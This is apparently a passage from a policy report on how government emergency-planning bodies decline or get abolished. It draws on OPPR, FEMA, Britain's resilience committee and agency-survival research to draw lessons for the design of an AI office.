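Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told CNN that a president cannot dismantle an agency Congress created. Murray agreed that Trump could not legally disband OPPR. But leaving it empty had much the same effect as disbanding it, and a government lawyer could argue that an office without a director still exists.

Few people, if any, could sue over the empty office. A person suing in federal court normally has to show a specific injury that the government caused and a judge could remedy. Fear of the next pandemic is too general to count, and someone who caught measles would have to show that a staffed office would have prevented it. The departing staff had little to sue over, since most were on loan from agencies that kept paying them.

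Individual members of Congress would probably fail too. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members could not sue over a new law that they said weakened Congress's power. The president personally chooses the director, and the Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the main law for challenging federal agencies does not cover the president's own actions.

Congress can pressure a president by withholding money or refusing to confirm nominees, but neither works well here. OPPR had no budget of its own, and cutting its funding would only have helped Trump close it. The director does not need Senate confirmation, so senators had no hearing at which to ask about the office. They could have blocked other nominees or withheld money from another part of the White House until Trump filled the job, but that would have required a majority, and Trump's party controlled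 both chambers.

A dedicated budget would have given Congress a better legal claim. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to refuse to spend money Congress has provided, and it lets the head of Congress's audit office sue for the money's release. If OPPR had had $6.8 million in its own account, leaving the office empty might have become a spending dispute that a court could hear. Even then, a judge could more easily order the money released than make a president choose a capable director.

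The law's reporting requirement also had little effect. A report to Congress was due at the end of June 2026, when the office had no staff to write it. Democrats will control both chambers from January and can call hearings on what happened, but hearings cannot fill the post either.

OPPR's separate legal status did make outside scrutiny easier, because the public could request its records. The NSC's records have much stronger protection from disclosure, as Goodman explained. In July, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) asked OPPR and the health department for their pandemic plans, including any playbook in use. These requests may show how little the office was doing, but they cannot force the government to staff it.

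### COVID-19 in 2020

Cameron wrote in March 2020 that closing the directorate had clearly contributed to a slow response to COVID-19, but she acknowledged that nobody could assess the full impact. Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, told Congress it would be nice if the office still existed but would not call closing it a mistake, according to Riechmann in *Trump disbanded NSC pandemic unit that experts had praised*.

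The most relevant evidence comes from Crimson Contagion, an exercise the administration ran from January to August 2019. Federal agencies argued over who was in charge, and states could not work out what equipment was available. Much the same happened in 2020. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022) cites the exercise as a sign that officials understood the problems and did not fix them. A stronger White House unit might have pressed agencies to settle those arguments before the virus arrived, but the exercise did not compare results with and without such a unit.

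Other failures had little to do with the 2018 merger. The government handed out more than 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced them, even in the seven years Obama remained president. In 2015 government scientists estimated that a severe flu outbreak would require at least 1.7 billion N95 masks. A faulty test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) slowed screening early in 2020, and the agency's staff in China had already fallen from about 47 to 14. A coordinator might have noticed these problems but would have needed money and cooperation from others to solve them.

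Witek and Schwartz also looked at Canada and South Korea. Canada created a permanent public health agency after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but its preparations also got worse over time. In late 2018 officials told its unit for detecting foreign outbreaks to focus on domestic issues, and a warehouse closure in 2019 led to the disposal of two million expired masks. South Korea stayed better prepared, probably in part because it had suffered a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, only five years before COVID-19. The comparison covers just three countries, but it suggests that an organisation can stay open and still stop doing its original job.

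### The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

The United States had a record measles outbreak while OPPR was empty, and by July 2026 the Ebola outbreak in Congo was on course to become the largest ever recorded. Gostin said the country was much less prepared than it had been for COVID-19. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, denied this and said the administration had sent money and supplies to central Africa, evacuated American citizens and restricted travel.

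Jeremy Konyndyk, a former State Department official, said that American health workers who saw unexplained cases of haemorrhagic fever no longer had anyone to report them to, according to HealthDay's *Trump Admin Bars Key U.S. Researchers From Global Virus Response Talk* (2026). He may be right, but he gave no example of a lost warning. His complaint also concerned a much larger network than OPPR. The administration had dismantled the US foreign-aid agency and left the World Health Organization, and the CDC had lost about a quarter of its staff. Any of these changes could have done more harm than the White House vacancies.

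There is better evidence that the vacancies slowed policy. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days, but the White House science office had still not released them in July 2026. A former official told NOTUS that the people working on the rules kept leaving. Agencies also went from meeting weekly on bird flu at the end of Biden's term to meeting about twice a month in early 2025. Neither the delay nor the drop in meetings proves that anyone fell ill as a result, but both affect the work a coordinating office exists to do.

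### What each side would build next

People who prefer the NSC think OPPR was badly designed. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) argues that a separate office divided pandemic work from the rest of biodefence. It recommends putting the national security adviser in charge and hiring more NSC staff. It also criticises staff cuts at the White House, where as many as 30 people worked on biological threats under Biden and, at times since, nobody has done so full time. This plan would give the work a powerful sponsor, but it depends on a president who wants to keep the staff.

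Supporters of a separate office want one leader who cannot set epidemics aside when a war starts. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* recommended such a leader in 2017, focused only on health security. Murray still believes that Congress was right to keep OPPR apart from the NSC. OPPR's history is stronger evidence that a dedicated team is valuable than that a law protects one. The law had already given the office a name and a set of duties when the White House wanted to revive it in 2026, but Biden had revived the NSC directorate in a day without any law.

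Witek and Schwartz would add safeguards outside the office. They cite research on the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, after which government-mandated advisory councils helped keep safety measures in place for two decades. They admit it is unclear whether such councils would work for pandemics.

A law creating an AI emergency office could correct several of OPPR's weaknesses. It could give the office its own budget and permanent staff, provide for a career deputy to run it whenever the director's post is vacant, and require Congress's auditors to report if the staff falls below a set number. The deputy would matter most in the first months of a new presidency, when borrowed experts leave and the new president has not yet chosen a director.

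## How older emergency-planning bodies were abolished or absorbed

OPPR lost its staff, but the law that created it stayed in force. In 1973, by contrast, Richard Nixon abolished a White House emergency office, using a power that presidents no longer have.

### The Office of Emergency Preparedness

The Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP) grew out of preparations for war. In 1950 President Harry Truman set up an Office of Defense Mobilization to get industry ready for a major conflict, and a separate civil defence agency to plan for attacks on American cities. President Dwight Eisenhower merged the two inside the Executive Office of the President in 1958. President John F. Kennedy moved most civil defence work to the Pentagon in 1961, and the remaining office became the OEP in 1968.

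Eisenhower's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1958* transferred the merged agencies' duties to the president, who could delegate them to any official or agency. The Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP) therefore did much of its work only as long as the president chose to delegate it there.

OEP wrote emergency plans, ran federal disaster relief and supervised other agencies' preparations, and its director sat on the NSC. This was close to what Wasil and colleagues later proposed for AI.

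On 26 January 1973, six days after his second inauguration, Nixon asked Congress to let him abolish the Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP). In his message, printed in the United States Code with *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), he said he wanted a smaller Executive Office that would set policy and leave departments to run programmes. He also argued that OEP had coordinated the departments so well that they could now do the work themselves.

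The second reason is doubtful because the same plan closed the White House science office and a council on space policy, and Nixon praised their achievements too. A simpler explanation for all three closures is that he wanted a smaller staff. OEP's director, General George Lincoln, had retired earlier that month, so the office also had no established leader to defend it.

Nixon divided OEP's work among several agencies.

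| OEP's job | Who took it over in 1973 |
|---|---|
| Planning for civil emergencies and disaster relief | Department of Housing and Urban Development |
| Keeping civilian government running after a military attack | General Services Administration, which manages federal property |
| Stockpiles and the supply of resources in wartime | General Services Administration |
| Investigating imports that might threaten national security | Treasury |
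| Rapid coordination between agencies in an emergency | The White House, under the president's assistant for executive management |
| The director's seat on the NSC | Nobody |

Each choice made some sense on its own, since the housing department had offices around the country and the Treasury already studied trade. But after the change, nobody's main job was to make these plans fit together, and a White House assistant with other work to do would coordinate the response to a fast-moving emergency.

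Nixon also expected the housing department to become part of a new Department of Community Development, which Congress never created. He estimated in his message that closing the science office and the space council would save more than $2 million a year, but gave no separate figure for OEP.

In 1973, a president's reorganisation plan took effect unless either chamber of Congress voted against it within 60 days. Neither chamber voted against the plan to abolish the Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP), which closed on 1 July 1973. The law that allowed such plans lapsed in 1984. A president who wants to get rid of an office like the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) must now either persuade Congress to repeal the law that created it or leave it unstaffed.

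Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, but emergency planning stayed scattered for nearly six years, and state governors complained about dealing with so many federal agencies. In June 1978 President Jimmy Carter proposed merging five agencies from four departments into a new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In his *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress* (1978), he promised to unify the main emergency functions "for the first time" and make them directly accountable to the president. FEMA opened on 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

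The harm done by scattering OEP's functions is hard to estimate. The governors' complaints and Carter's decision to reverse the change suggest that it worked badly, but they don't show that OEP's absence made any particular disaster worse.

### FEMA's rise and its absorption into Homeland Security

FEMA spent much of its first decade preparing for nuclear war. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, federal help arrived so slowly that some members of Congress wanted to abolish the agency.

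In 1993 President Bill Clinton chose James Lee Witt to run the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Witt had led the emergency office in Arkansas while Clinton was governor, and was the first FEMA director with experience in emergency management. He shifted the agency's focus from nuclear war to natural disasters and had supplies sent towards storms before they made landfall. FEMA was an independent agency, so Witt reported to the president, and Clinton gave him cabinet rank in 1996.

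Witt had a formal line to President Clinton, an old working relationship with him, and technical knowledge. Because he had all three, it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Clinton could not pass the relationship on to his successor, although George W. Bush's first FEMA director, Joe Allbaugh, was also well connected, having managed Bush's 2000 campaign.

FEMA lost its independence despite Allbaugh's connections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush and Congress combined 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security so that one organisation would be responsible for protecting the country from terrorism. FEMA joined it on 1 March 2003. Its head now answered to a cabinet secretary whose main concern was preventing another attack, and FEMA had to compete for money with border guards and airport security.

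On 13 July 2005 Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, announced another reorganization of FEMA, in which he would break up the directorate that housed it. Bea (2005), in *Organization and Mission of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Directorate*, gives 1 October as the planned starting date. FEMA would report directly to Chertoff but would be smaller, because other officials would take over its work on preparedness.

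### Whether the merger caused the failures after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, before Chertoff's changes took effect. New Orleans flooded, and thousands of people waited for days without enough food, water or transport. Critics blamed several things, including FEMA's place in Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (2006).

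Critics of FEMA's 2003 merger into the Department of Homeland Security argue that it took away what had made the agency effective under James Lee Witt. It put a secretary between FEMA and the president, and terrorism received money and attention that might have gone to storms. Witt warned Congress in 2004 that the country's ability to respond to disasters had declined since the merger.

But FEMA's head could still reach the White House. Michael Brown, who led the agency during Katrina, later told senators that he had bypassed his boss, Chertoff, and dealt directly with the president's aides, so a lack of access cannot be the whole explanation. Bypassing Chertoff may even have made things worse, because Chertoff was legally responsible for managing the federal response and needed the same information.

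Official investigations found several other causes. The Congressional Research Service (2006) summarised reports from Congress, the White House and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that blamed the losses partly on questionable leadership decisions, organisational failures, overwhelmed communications and weak legal powers. GAO's *Emergency Management* (2009) says Katrina exposed weaknesses in leadership, capabilities and accountability at every level of government. Moving FEMA elsewhere in government would not have repaired the city's badly designed flood defences or started the evacuation earlier.

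FEMA's record in other disasters also weakens the case against the merger. While independent, it performed badly after Andrew but much better in the Midwest floods of 1993, when Witt was in charge. It failed in Katrina after becoming part of Homeland Security, but in 2012, still within the department, it earned wide praise for its response to Hurricane Sandy under Craig Fugate, who had run Florida's emergency agency.

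In these four cases, the experience of the person in charge fits the results better than FEMA's position in government does. The comparison is rough, because the storms were very different and Fugate benefited from reforms that Congress passed after Katrina. Brown had also worked at FEMA since 2001, although his earlier career had little to do with emergencies. The merger probably weakened FEMA, but the evidence does not show that an independent FEMA under the same leader would have done well.

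### The protections Congress added in 2006

Congress kept FEMA in Homeland Security but tried to protect it from the rest of the department. The law it passed in October 2006 reorganised FEMA, widened its authority and set new conditions on its work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* (2007) explains. Its main protections were unusually direct:

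- FEMA must remain a distinct organisation within the department.
- The secretary may not substantially reduce its duties, or its ability to carry them out, unless Congress passes a law allowing it.
- Its administrator must know emergency management and have at least five years of executive experience.
- The administrator is the president's principal adviser on emergency management, and may make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary.

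According to GAO, the law also required a plan to improve FEMA's workforce, allowed bonuses to recruit and keep staff, and provided for a reserve of people to call up in a disaster.

These rules faced their hardest test after January 2025. President Trump wanted states to take over much of FEMA's work. "We want to wean off of FEMA," he said in June 2025, according to Mountain Media News' *Trump nominates ousted FEMA chief to return*. He set up a council to review the agency and dismissed every member of an advisory council that Congress had created.

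The rule about qualifications had little effect while FEMA had only temporary leaders. The first of them, Cameron Hamilton, told a House hearing in May 2025 that eliminating FEMA would not be in the public's interest. The administration fired him the next day (Los Angeles Times, *Trump's pick to lead FEMA pledges to be 'fair and reasonable'*, 2026). FEMA had no Senate-confirmed head until August 2026, when Hamilton got the job. He had held posts related to emergency response at two federal departments but had never been a state or local emergency manager.

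Homeland Security also controlled FEMA's spending much more closely than the 2006 law might suggest, although Kristi Noem, then the secretary, had not formally removed any of FEMA's duties. She insisted on personally approving any expense above $100,000, according to WTOP News' *Mullin presents a different vision for FEMA, sparking cautious hope* (2026). Members of both parties said this slowed disaster relief. Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'* reported that spending restrictions delayed search-and-rescue teams by more than 72 hours during the 2025 floods in Texas. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, promised at his confirmation hearing to drop the approval rule.

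FEMA's workforce fell by 22% between January 2025 and June 2026, to about 20,300 (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). GAO warned that staffing was critically low. Most of the loss came from firings, buyouts and a hiring freeze that Trump applied across the government. A law that limits what the homeland security secretary can do to FEMA gives it little protection from government-wide staff cuts ordered by a president.

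FEMA nevertheless survived. The review council requested public comments and received more than 11,700. The Congressional Research Service cited an outside group's analysis, which found that most of them overwhelmingly supported keeping FEMA's capacity. Council members had argued over a draft proposal to halve the agency's staff. On 7 May 2026, the council instead approved a final report that recommended a smaller workforce spread beyond Washington, higher thresholds for disaster aid and faster lump-sum payments to states. Many of the larger changes would probably require legislation.

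FEMA's future is still uncertain. An internal memo of 6 October 2026 proposed closing some of its offices, including ones that work to make communities more resilient to disasters, and moving the staff who plan how to keep government running in a crisis, according to UA.News' *Trump administration considers reducing FEMA centralization*. David Richardson, who led FEMA for part of 2025, wrote in *Last Chance* that a leaked plan would wind down routine disaster aid within six months. But he doubted that officials would carry it out, because they fear headlines saying that staff cuts have left FEMA unready for a major disaster.

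Some members of Congress think the 2003 merger was the real mistake. The House's leading FEMA bill would take the agency out of Homeland Security (Recamara 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). A committee approved the bill in September 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by the following July (Davidson 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). The committee's chairman, Sam Graves, complained in *Chairman Graves Opening Statement* that Congress had passed "reform after reform" since the merger without fixing the agency.

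Representative Jared Moskowitz, a former emergency manager, wants FEMA to be an independent agency with cabinet rank. Fox News' *Bipartisan lawmakers push to remove Secret Service from DHS* notes that independence would probably shield FEMA from another long lapse in Homeland Security's funding, like the 76-day one that ended in April 2026. That lapse began as a dispute over immigration, and an AI office inside a large department could likewise lose its funding over an issue unrelated to its work.

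### Britain's missing ministerial committee

In 2010 Prime Minister David Cameron created a National Security Council, a cabinet committee that mostly dealt with deliberate threats such as terrorism. He gave emergency planning to a sub-committee called Threats, Hazards, Resilience and Contingencies. Oliver Letwin, a cabinet minister close to Cameron, ran the sub-committee and chaired it when the prime minister was away.

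The sub-committee reviewed dangers that might disrupt the country over the next six months and oversaw preparations for a flu pandemic. Civil servants in the Cabinet Office could coordinate departments but not direct them. Cameron argued that a minister whom the prime minister listened to could get departments to act, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024).

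In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The exercise showed that Britain's plans and capabilities were not good enough. The sub-committee discussed it in February 2017, when Theresa May, by then prime minister, called pandemic flu the greatest risk facing the country. Ministers agreed to examine whether people outside essential jobs should stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to consider more radical ways to stop a virus from spreading.

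The sub-committee never met again. It came off the list of cabinet committees in July 2019, the month Boris Johnson replaced May. Katharine Hammond, who led the civil servants responsible for emergency planning, told the Inquiry that ministers could have revived it, but accepted that it had in effect been abolished. When Covid-19 arrived, no group of ministers was overseeing this work across departments.

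A board of officials was supposed to carry out the lessons of Cygnus. Its work plan left out all three of the ideas that ministers had agreed to examine, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons had still not been fully carried out.

#### The effect of a no-deal Brexit

The usual explanation is that officials were busy with Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, and there is strong evidence that this slowed the work. In January 2019 Hammond's team paused everything except the no-deal preparations and a few essential tasks. Scotland's pandemic flu board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly for the same reason. Northern Ireland stopped updating its plans for extra hospital and care capacity throughout 2019.

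But the dates do not fit Brexit as the only cause. The sub-committee last met almost two years before Hammond's team stopped most other work. In August 2017, Hammond was already warning that the health department had too few people on the programme. By April 2018, the programme's completion date had slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. Hallett concluded that the work would have been late even without Yellowhammer.

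Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that the no-deal preparations had helped. Dowden said they had made Britain "match fit" by adding about 15,000 staff whom the government could move to the pandemic response. Officials also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of medicines. Hallett accepted that the preparations had brought benefits but criticised a system that had to stop preparing for one emergency to prepare for another.

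Keeping the sub-committee might not have changed much. At its last meeting, ministers did not discuss Exercise Cygnus's central finding that the country was unprepared. The exercise covered only flu, so a government that had followed every recommendation would still have lacked a system for testing and tracing millions of people. But regular meetings would have forced somebody to explain to the prime minister why the work was late.

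#### What replaced it

Hallett recommended a committee in each of the UK's governments, chaired by its leader or deputy leader, alongside the independent body that ministers later declined to create. The UK government set up a single cabinet committee for resilience. In January 2025 a Cabinet Office minister told MPs that he chaired it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He was less senior than the chair Hallett wanted, though Letwin's experience suggests that this can work if the minister is close enough to the prime minister.

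Prime Minister Burnham chairs his new cabinet committee on AI, but it has no more legal protection than Cameron's sub-committee had. A prime minister can end such a committee without telling Parliament, by not calling another meeting.

### Four causes of decline

Leaders often rearrange the offices near the top of government when they take over or start a new term. Nixon was starting a second term, Johnson had just taken over, and so had John Bolton when he merged the pandemic directorate in 2018. In each case the emergency office was one of several that changed or closed at about the same time, so its own performance may have had little to do with the decision. A founding law can do more about this cause than about the others, now that presidents cannot abolish offices by sending Congress a plan. No such law stood in Johnson's way.

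An office can also lose its staff to a rival priority while keeping its name and duties, which makes the loss harder to notice. Brexit was an extreme case, but an official told the Inquiry that other events had diverted the Cabinet Office from planned emergency work at least 32 times since 2009. The same small group responded to crises and prepared for them, so each new crisis interrupted the preparation. An AI office that did both jobs would face the same problem. Reserving some of its staff for planning would help, provided their managers could not reassign them whenever a serious incident occurred.

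An office merged into a larger organisation has to compete with that organisation's main mission. FEMA had to compete with counterterrorism, and British flood and epidemic planners worked inside a national security staff. Hammond thought deliberate threats got more attention partly because they seemed more alarming and easier to prevent. A merger can also bring money, staff and a cabinet secretary's support, so Katrina is uncertain evidence against merging. An AI coordinator would compete with cyber-defence in CISA, or with economic growth in the Commerce Department.

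Success, meaning years without a disaster, is the hardest cause to establish, because officials seldom admit that they have stopped worrying. In these cases, leaders mostly still believed in the danger but had too much confidence in the preparations. Nixon claimed that the departments could now handle disasters, not that disasters had become rare. May called a pandemic the country's greatest risk at the last meeting of the committee responsible for it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, said he had been reassured that an organised programme existed to carry out the lessons of Cygnus, but he did not know that its board had stopped meeting.

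## What research finds about which agencies survive

People remember offices that closed or lost their staff, such as the Office of Emergency Preparedness and OPPR, but seldom notice those that last for decades. Well-known cases therefore cannot show how often government bodies end, or whether a founding law usually protects them. Political scientists have tried to answer these questions by counting endings across hundreds of agencies.

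### Kaufman's two lists

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common opinion that government agencies rarely die. He compared the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 organisations, about 15%, had gone, so the opinion seemed mostly right.

Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. He missed agencies that opened and closed between the two years he compared, such as any that lasted only from 1933 to 1943. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that his list over-represented organisations doing the core work of the state, which governments seldom drop.

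### How Lewis counted endings

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the problem by following every agency from its creation. In the United States Government Manual, an official directory whose appendix lists agencies that have ended, he found 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He reports this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

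Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or was moved whole into a larger one. By his rules, FEMA survived its move into Homeland Security in 2003. But an agency could end even if its work continued. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining functions.

He left out advisory bodies and offices too small to appear in the Manual. That would have excluded the Cyber Safety Review Board, an advisory committee, and probably an NSC directorate with a handful of staff.

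### What a hazard rate measures

The share of agencies that ended is hard to interpret, because an agency founded in 1990 had only seven years in which to end. Lewis therefore used the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. An agency open for ten years contributes ten "agency-years" to the data. Lewis counted 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years, or about 3.9% a year.

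If 100 agencies open on the same day and face a constant hazard rate of 4% a year, four end in the first year. In the second year the 4% applies to the remaining 96, so about 92 are left. After ten years 66 are still open, and after 17 years half have gone. The number open after ten years would be 82 if the rate were 2%, and 50 if it were 6.7%.

Those two alternatives are close to effects that Lewis found. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as agencies created by executive action. A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the hazard by about 67%. (Presidents change, so few agencies would face the higher rate for ten years running.)

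The hazard of termination was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. It more than tripled when one party had created the agency while in full control and the other party now had full control. An AI office created in 2027 would start under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, and divided government is safer for an agency. Its greatest legal danger would come later, when a party that disliked the office held both the presidency and Congress.

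### Budgets, fixed terms and boards

Besides writing an agency into law, Congress can give it features that limit a president's influence. Lewis (2004) examined such features in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, using a slightly revised list of 423 agencies.

| Feature | How many agencies had it | Estimated effect on surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
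| A founding statute | 42% | Chance 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Freedom from the usual White House budget review | 39 agencies | About 60%, against 20% for others |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 59 agencies | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limits on how many leaders come from one party | 23 agencies | More than twice as likely |
| Regulatory work | Not given | About 48%, against 25% |

The result for fixed terms is the weakest in the table, since it passed only a lenient statistical test. The budget result is much stronger. The budget group includes agencies that send their budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, as the NTSB does.

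Agencies with a single head were about three times as likely as boards and commissions to reach 50 years. But adding Lewis's estimates together suggests that a board with fixed terms and limits on how many members can come from one party would last about two and a half times as long as a single-headed agency with neither. An AI review board without these protections could be less durable than a single-headed agency.

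### Offices close to the president

Lewis expected agencies close to the president to be easier to abolish. Boin and colleagues tested this on 63 organisations created between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. They scored each organisation's distance from the president from 1 (the Executive Office) to 5 (bodies such as government corporations). In their simplest model, each step away from the president cut the hazard of abolition by about 20%.

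The result changed when the analysis accounted for each organisation's type of work, including whether it existed to relieve the poverty of the 1930s. Being close to the president then protected an organisation for about the first 4.4 years, but made it less likely to survive after that. This is plausible because a president has reason to protect a new office and the next president may not.

This finding is also fragile. When Boin and colleagues recorded only whether an organisation was inside the executive office and cabinet structure, they described the reverse, with distance helping at first and hurting after about 14 years. Their estimates for that measure are too imprecise to establish any effect. The figure of 4.4 years is therefore not a reliable basis for designing an AI office.

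The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Office of the President* offers a simpler explanation. Some units in the Executive Office have lasted and others were brief experiments, depending largely on how useful presidents found them. This is a historical judgement, not a statistical finding, but it fits the pandemic offices well.

### The risky years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises to a peak and then falls, whereas an older theory held that it is highest at the start and steadily declines. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or a visible failure. Closing it is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait for more evidence. After some years they have identified and closed the worst agencies, and most of those that remain are acceptable to them.

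They tested this on 398 of Lewis's agencies, excluding temporary ones. Of the 398, 227 had ended. The data supported the rise and fall in risk but did not show exactly when it peaks. The article's abstract puts the peak at five years and its conclusion puts it at 12. A more flexible model could not distinguish the second year from the fifth. We can more safely say that the risk peaks sometime in the first dozen years. ONCD is five years old, so it is still in that period.

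Carpenter and Lewis's finer breakdown of how agencies were created implies that the yearly risk of a legal ending was about 65% lower for agencies created by statute than for those created by executive order, and about 32% lower for those a department created by its own order. CAISI is closest to the department-created agencies. If the averages applied to it, a bill like H.R. 9363 would roughly halve its yearly risk by establishing it in statute.

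Large budget deficits made governments less likely to end agencies. Closing an agency costs money at first, and another body usually has to take over its duties. A government short of money can save more quickly by cutting staff, which these data would not record.

### British agencies

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, compared twelve studies, several of them British. James and co-authors found that 109 of 153 British agencies (71%) ended over 23 years. Greasley and Hanretty found that 58% of their British sample ended, also over 23 years.

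James and co-authors found that agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to end than others. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that drew heavy media attention. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to end. This suggests that good work alone may not protect an AI office.

Greasley and Hanretty found that right-wing governments ended more agencies in ordinary times, but that left-wing governments became more likely to end them as public debt rose. High debt was most dangerous for agencies in their third to seventh years, which roughly agrees with the American findings on age.

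The British percentages are not directly comparable with Lewis's because Greasley and Hanretty counted a change of name as an ending and Lewis did not. CAISI, which has changed its name twice, would have ended twice by their definition but never by Lewis's. Kuipers and colleagues suggest recording each kind of change separately so that researchers can decide later which ones matter.

### Emptying as a problem of measurement

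A study that counts only legal endings would record OPPR as having survived continuously since 2022, including the year when it had no staff. Carpenter and Lewis knew that an agency could stop operating while still existing in law. They left such cases out because they thought them rare, often a step towards a legal ending, and likely to look much like legal endings in a model.

These assumptions were reasonable for their period, but OPPR lost its staff and still existed in law. All these studies also predate the staff cuts of 2025. Ballotpedia's *Executive Office of the President* listed 11 divisions under Biden and five in April 2025, but the missing offices may still have existed in law.

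Laws often leave room for a president to empty an agency because Congress expects presidents to hold back. *Congressional Expectations of Presidential Self-Restraint* examines laws on appointments since the 1970s, including those for the FEMA administrator and the director of national intelligence. It finds that lawmakers relied on presidents not to use their lawful powers against a law's stated purpose. A researcher who records only whether the law still exists will not notice when a president stops holding back.

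The counts can also make success look like failure. Four narcotics agencies ended when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, although federal drug enforcement became stronger. If Congress merged CAISI into a larger AI regulator, CAISI might count as terminated under Lewis's method.

A better study would record every year whether each office had a director, how many people worked there, what it spent and whether it delivered the reports it owed. Researchers could have used the first two measures to flag OPPR within months.

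### Other reasons for caution

Congress may write an agency into law because the agency already has strong supporters, who would have defended it however it was created. Lewis's results held after he adjusted for each agency's type of work and the politics at its creation. But he had no measure of how much support an agency had from the groups it served, though he said one would have been ideal.

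The New Deal organisations offer a partial test of whether creation by law helps agencies survive, because they all began under one president and one party during the same economic crisis. Those created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the rest. But creation by law had no clear effect once Boin and colleagues controlled for other differences. With only 63 organisations, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the finding weakens the case for a statute without overturning it.

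Few of the agencies in these studies had coordination as their main job. Lewis separated out regulators, agencies that decide legal cases and agencies that fund themselves through sales, but not coordinators. A regulator has companies that must deal with it and a drug agency has investigations under way, but a coordinator's main users are other departments, some of which may welcome its closure.

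### What the findings imply for AI designs

In the table, "data" marks a result from the studies and "inference" marks a judgement based on the cases or on how the design works. The studies cover agencies that existed long before anyone proposed an AI office, so their results give a rough idea of relative risk but do not predict how long a particular body will last.

| Design | Risk of a legal ending | Risk of emptying |
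|---|---|---|
| White House unit or task force with no founding law | High. Data: agencies created by executive order had nearly three times the yearly risk of those created by statute. | High. Inference: the president can reassign everyone at once. |
| White House office with a founding law | Lower. Data: a statute roughly halves the risk, but results on closeness to the president conflict. | High. Inference: OPPR emptied with its law intact. |
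| Testing centre inside a department, with no founding law | Medium. Data: the risk is about twice that of an agency created by statute. | Medium. Inference: staff have permanent jobs, but the department controls the money. |
| AI regulator with a founding law | Low. Data: regulators were nearly twice as likely to last 50 years. | Medium. Inference: companies would notice its absence, though some might welcome it. |
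| New AI duties for an existing agency such as CISA | Low for the agency. Data: risk falls after the first dozen years or so. | High for the AI work. Inference: managers can move staff to other duties. |
| Independent board with a founding law, fixed terms and party limits | Lowest. Data: these protections outweigh the weakness of boards. | Medium. Inference: vacancies can leave it without a quorum. |

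The board's rating may now be too favourable, because Lewis's data predate *Trump v. Slaughter* and a fixed term may no longer protect a board member from removal. Separate budget requests were linked to much longer survival and should still help. Congress could give an AI body of any design the right to make them.
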